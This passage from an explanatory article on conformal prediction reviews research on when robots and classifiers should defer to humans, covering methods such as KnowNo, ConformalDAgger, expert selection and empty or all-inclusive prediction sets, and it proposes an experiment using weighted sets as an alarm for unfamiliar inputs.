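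As at the clinic, an option's score is one minus the probability that the model gives it, and the threshold comes from scenarios with known answers (400 here). If only one option meets the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows a person the options that meet the threshold, and the person picks one or stops the robot.

If the person always answers correctly, the plan is wrong only when the set leaves out the right option, so a coverage guarantee is also a guarantee of correct plans. Ren and colleagues tightened the threshold so that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets. For tasks with several steps, they scored the whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gives to any correct step.

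Experiments on real robots compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds options to the prediction set until the model's probabilities for them reach a chosen total. The simpler rule was tuned to produce equally good plans, so the two methods differ mainly in how often the robot asks for help.

| Task and target | Rule | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
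| Sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, but it needed a lot of help. In the sorting task, it asked for help at least once in 92% of runs. In the kitchen, the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee doesn't cover those failures.

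When Ren and colleagues switched to a language model that favoured certain letters regardless of the options, 87% of plans were still correct, but the robot would have asked for help 86% of the time. A worse model therefore leads to more questions. With the weighted alarm, the number of questions would have stayed the same, because the alarm does not depend on the model.

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. If the robot moves from an office kitchen to a workshop, the language model might give 95% probability to a wrong step. The set would then contain only that step, and the robot would carry it out without asking. The weighted alarm could catch this only if the shift is large. With 400 calibration scenarios and a permitted error of 15%, workshop scenarios would have to be about 71 times more common during deployment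 than in the calibration source.

### Updating the threshold from corrections

A robot can also adjust its prediction sets while it works. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConformalDAgger, a method for robots that learn by copying an expert. The robot puts an interval around its planned movement and, whenever the expert steps in, checks whether the expert's movement falls inside it. With a 90% target, the interval widens nine times as much when the movement falls outside as it narrows when the movement falls inside, so the changes cancel out when one movement in ten falls outside. The adjustments are larger when feedback is rare. In the long run, coverage approaches the target for any sequence of inputs, even if the expert changes strategy.

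The robot asks for help when the interval becomes wider than a threshold. In a simulation, it had to carry a cup to the place an expert preferred. The simulated expert stepped in about 20% of the time whether or not the robot asked. When the expert began to prefer a different place, the share of time under expert control rose from about 20% to about 60%. With an older method, which asks when several copies of the robot's policy disagree, the share stayed near 30%.

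Zhao and colleagues had to tune the threshold by hand. At 0.03, the robot asked for help 70% to 80% of the time in the first episode, before anything had changed. Values of 0.18 and above could keep it from asking at all. They chose 0.06.

ConformalDAgger did no better than the best older method when the robot started from a new position, which is a covariate shift. At any given moment, its interval has the same width for every input, familiar or not, and it widens only after the expert's corrections reveal mistakes. The weighted alarm can respond to the first unfamiliar input but, unlike ConformalDAgger, can't detect that the expert now wants something else.

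Zhao and colleagues deliberately avoided infinite intervals. An older method, adaptive conformal inference, lowers the permitted error rate after each miss and returns an infinite interval once that rate falls below zero. With a 90% target and a step size of 0.05, three misses in a row are enough to produce one. An infinite interval from that method indicates a run of recent misses, and the current input may be ordinary.

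### Telling an unclear request from an impossible one

A robot may hesitate because it doesn't know what the person wants or because it can't do the task. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) separate these cases in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* by adding "none of the above" to the options.

Their robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes the outcomes in words and judges which ones fit the request. The robot's response depends on the resulting prediction set:

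- If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, such as whether the person wants the block on the left or the right.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and later learns from the demonstration.

When a robot had to place a cup in one of two bins, an earlier method without calibrated sets succeeded on 80% of clear instructions and 50% of ambiguous ones. With calibrated sets and clarifying questions, success rose to 85% and 65%. After the robot also learned from demonstrations, success reached 90% and 80%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

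People also controlled the robot less, for about 6% of its steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever copies of its policy disagreed. Each clarifying question counts as one step, however long it takes to answer.

The calibration and test instructions came from the same distribution, so the experiment doesn't show how the robot would handle unfamiliar conditions. Simply adding the weighted alarm could also make the robot ask the wrong question. An all-inclusive set would contain every movement as well as "none of the above", and the robot would treat it as an ambiguous request. It might ask "left or right?" when the problem is that its calibration data contain almost nothing like the scene. To avoid this, the software would need to check the test weight first.

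### Choosing which expert to ask

If several people are available, the contents of a prediction set can help decide whom to ask. *No Need for Learning to Defer* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a method that accepts the model's answer when the set contains only one answer. When the set contains several, the method chooses the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart. For example, if the set contains "mole" and "melanoma", the case goes to the expert who best distinguishes those two, even if they often misjudge warts.

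They tested this on 10,000 images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses and nine simulated experts, whose accuracy ranged from 14% to 80%. Alone, three models were right 81% to 84% of the time. With the experts, they reached 90% to 91% accuracy while deferring 32% to 39% of images. The best method that learns when to defer had similar accuracy and deferred only 7% to 15%, partly because its training also improved the model. But it needed 8,000 labels from each expert, compared with 840.

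An all-inclusive set makes this choice of expert less precise, because the rule then picks the expert with the best record across all diagnoses. That record, like the calibration data, comes from cases like the old ones. A dermatologist who is excellent with clinic photographs may be much less accurate with blurred phone pictures, so an alarm is also a reason to check the expert's record on the new kind of input.

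Bary and colleagues also chose α by trying many values on 700 images and keeping the one with the highest accuracy. Used this way, α controls how often the system defers, but it is another setting to tune.

### When no answer fits

An empty set is another possible signal of unfamiliarity. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested their system on 15 datasets with two possible answers, such as fraud and no fraud. The system computes a separate threshold for each answer and defers whenever the set is empty or contains both. They interpret an empty set as a sign of unusual or out-of-distribution features.

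With a 90% target, sets built with separate thresholds contained the true answer in 92% of cases with rarer answers, compared with 31% for a single threshold. This method deferred 38% of all cases. When the penalty was 10 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, a version that takes these penalties into account had an average penalty of 0.31 per case, compared with 0.51 for a system that never deferred and used the best probability cut-off.

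These results don't show that empty sets detect unfamiliar inputs. The deferral rate counts empty sets and two-answer sets together, and the test cases came from the same datasets as the calibration cases.

With two answers whose probabilities add up to 1, the set is empty only when the model's probabilities are in the middle. Suppose the thresholds, the highest permitted scores, are 0.3 for "benign" and 0.4 for "melanoma". The set is then empty when the model gives melanoma a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. If the thresholds were 0.6 and 0.7, the set would contain both answers over the same range. Any one pair of thresholds can produce empty sets or two-answer sets, but not both. With either pair here, even a very strange photograph gets a single answer if the model gives melanoma a 99% probability.

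The right response to an empty prediction set depends on the score used to build it. With the simple score used at the clinic, Bary and colleagues send the case to the most accurate expert. With scores that add up the probabilities of the most likely answers, an empty set usually means the model is extremely confident, so they accept its answer without asking an expert.

The clinic's three photographs show how empty and all-inclusive sets differ. The ordinary threshold is 0.60. The weighted threshold is 0.85 for a sharp photograph and infinite for a blurred one.

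| Photograph | Ordinary set | Weighted set if sharp | Weighted set if blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: probably a mole | mole | mole | all three |
| B: mole or wart | mole, wart | mole, wart | all three |
| C: almost evenly split | empty | all three | all three |

C's ordinary set is empty because no answer fits well enough, while the blurred version of A gets a full set even though one answer fits very well.

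An input that sets off the alarm can't also have an empty weighted set, because an infinite threshold excludes nothing. So when the alarm goes off, an empty set can't signal that no answer fits. Engineers who want both signals can record the test weight and the lowest score among the candidate answers.

### What people gain from a very long list

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label photographs from a list of 1,000 labels. Some participants had no help from the model. The others saw its best guess, its ten best guesses with their probabilities, or a prediction set built for 95% coverage. Everyone could search the full list.

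Each person labelled 16 photographs, 12 of which the researchers had degraded with heavy blur, snow or frost. The table shows how often people correctly labelled the degraded photographs that were hard for the model.

| Average size of the prediction set | No help | Best guess | Ten best guesses | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

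People were nearly twice as accurate with sets of about 30 labels as they were without help, but sets of about 91 labels didn't improve their accuracy. The two rows use different photographs, ten in each, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of set size. In each row, the set contained the right label for nine of the ten photographs, but people found it only about half the time.

For the photographs with the largest prediction sets, the model's best guess was right only 10% of the time, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw no guess. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be better in such cases.

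Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, later wrote that some participants saw sets with more than 100 labels. The shift had invalidated the guarantee, but the sets still contained the right label for over 80% of the degraded photographs because the model became less confident and the sets grew. If a model remains confident about unfamiliar photographs, its ordinary sets stay small and may well omit the right label.

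Hullman suggests that a set with a misleading guarantee can still help if it encourages people to think more broadly or take uncertainty seriously. An all-inclusive set could have offered the participants in this experiment little more than that, because a list of 1,000 labels would have given them no information about the photograph and they could already search all the labels.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports that people make better decisions with ordinary prediction sets, which are longer when the model is less certain. The system in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) helps experts by narrowing down the possible labels, which an all-inclusive set doesn't do. When the clinic's software returns an all-inclusive set, the dermatologist would probably learn more from a short message that the software has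 seen few similar photographs than from a list of every diagnosis.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to use an all-inclusive weighted set as the signal to ask a person. Lawal and colleagues counted infinite intervals as abstentions but did not have a person answer the deferred cases. The lunar-lander test of SeqRejectron used disagreement between policies as the signal.

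The closest proposal, in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), is to send the cases with the largest sets to an expert. In one example with 100 possible labels, a fifth of the sets contained more than 15 labels. The paper's method instead uses a separate rule to choose which cases to defer, removes similar cases from the calibration data, and calibrates on the rest. This gives the kept cases their own coverage guarantee, but it assumes that the data distribution has not shifted.

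A direct test could use a robot like KnowNo's. Suppose workshop tasks are as common as the lamplit photographs in the earlier example, making up one in 1,000 tasks at the calibration source and one in five of the new tasks. The researchers set these frequencies, so they know the true density ratio. With a 90% coverage target, a workshop task would almost always produce an all-inclusive set with 400 calibration tasks and never with 2,500, although the larger sample would contain only two or three workshop tasks on average. Running both versions would show what happens when workshop tasks stop producing all-inclusive sets before the robot has much relevant data.

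Researchers should compare the alarm with other rules that make the robot ask for help equally often, about 20% of the time with the smaller sample. One rule could pick the tasks on which the model is least confident, and another could pick tasks at random. The main result should be the error rate on tasks the robot does alone, because overall coverage counts every full set as a success. Researchers would need about 850 tasks per rule to reliably detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%.

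The test should include a model that is good at workshop tasks and one that is confidently wrong about them. The confidence rule should do better with the good model, because most of the alarm's questions would be unnecessary. The alarm should do better with the confidently wrong model, because the confidence rule would miss many of that model's errors.

An experiment could randomly assign the people who answer the robot's questions to see the full list of options, a message that the robot has little relevant data, or no explanation. Comparing the groups would show whether the list or the message makes people more accurate or faster.

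The researchers could then repeat the test with estimated ratios and add tasks found in neither the calibration source nor the expected new conditions, such as a room seen through a broken camera. A rule that flags most workshop tasks might still fail to flag these.
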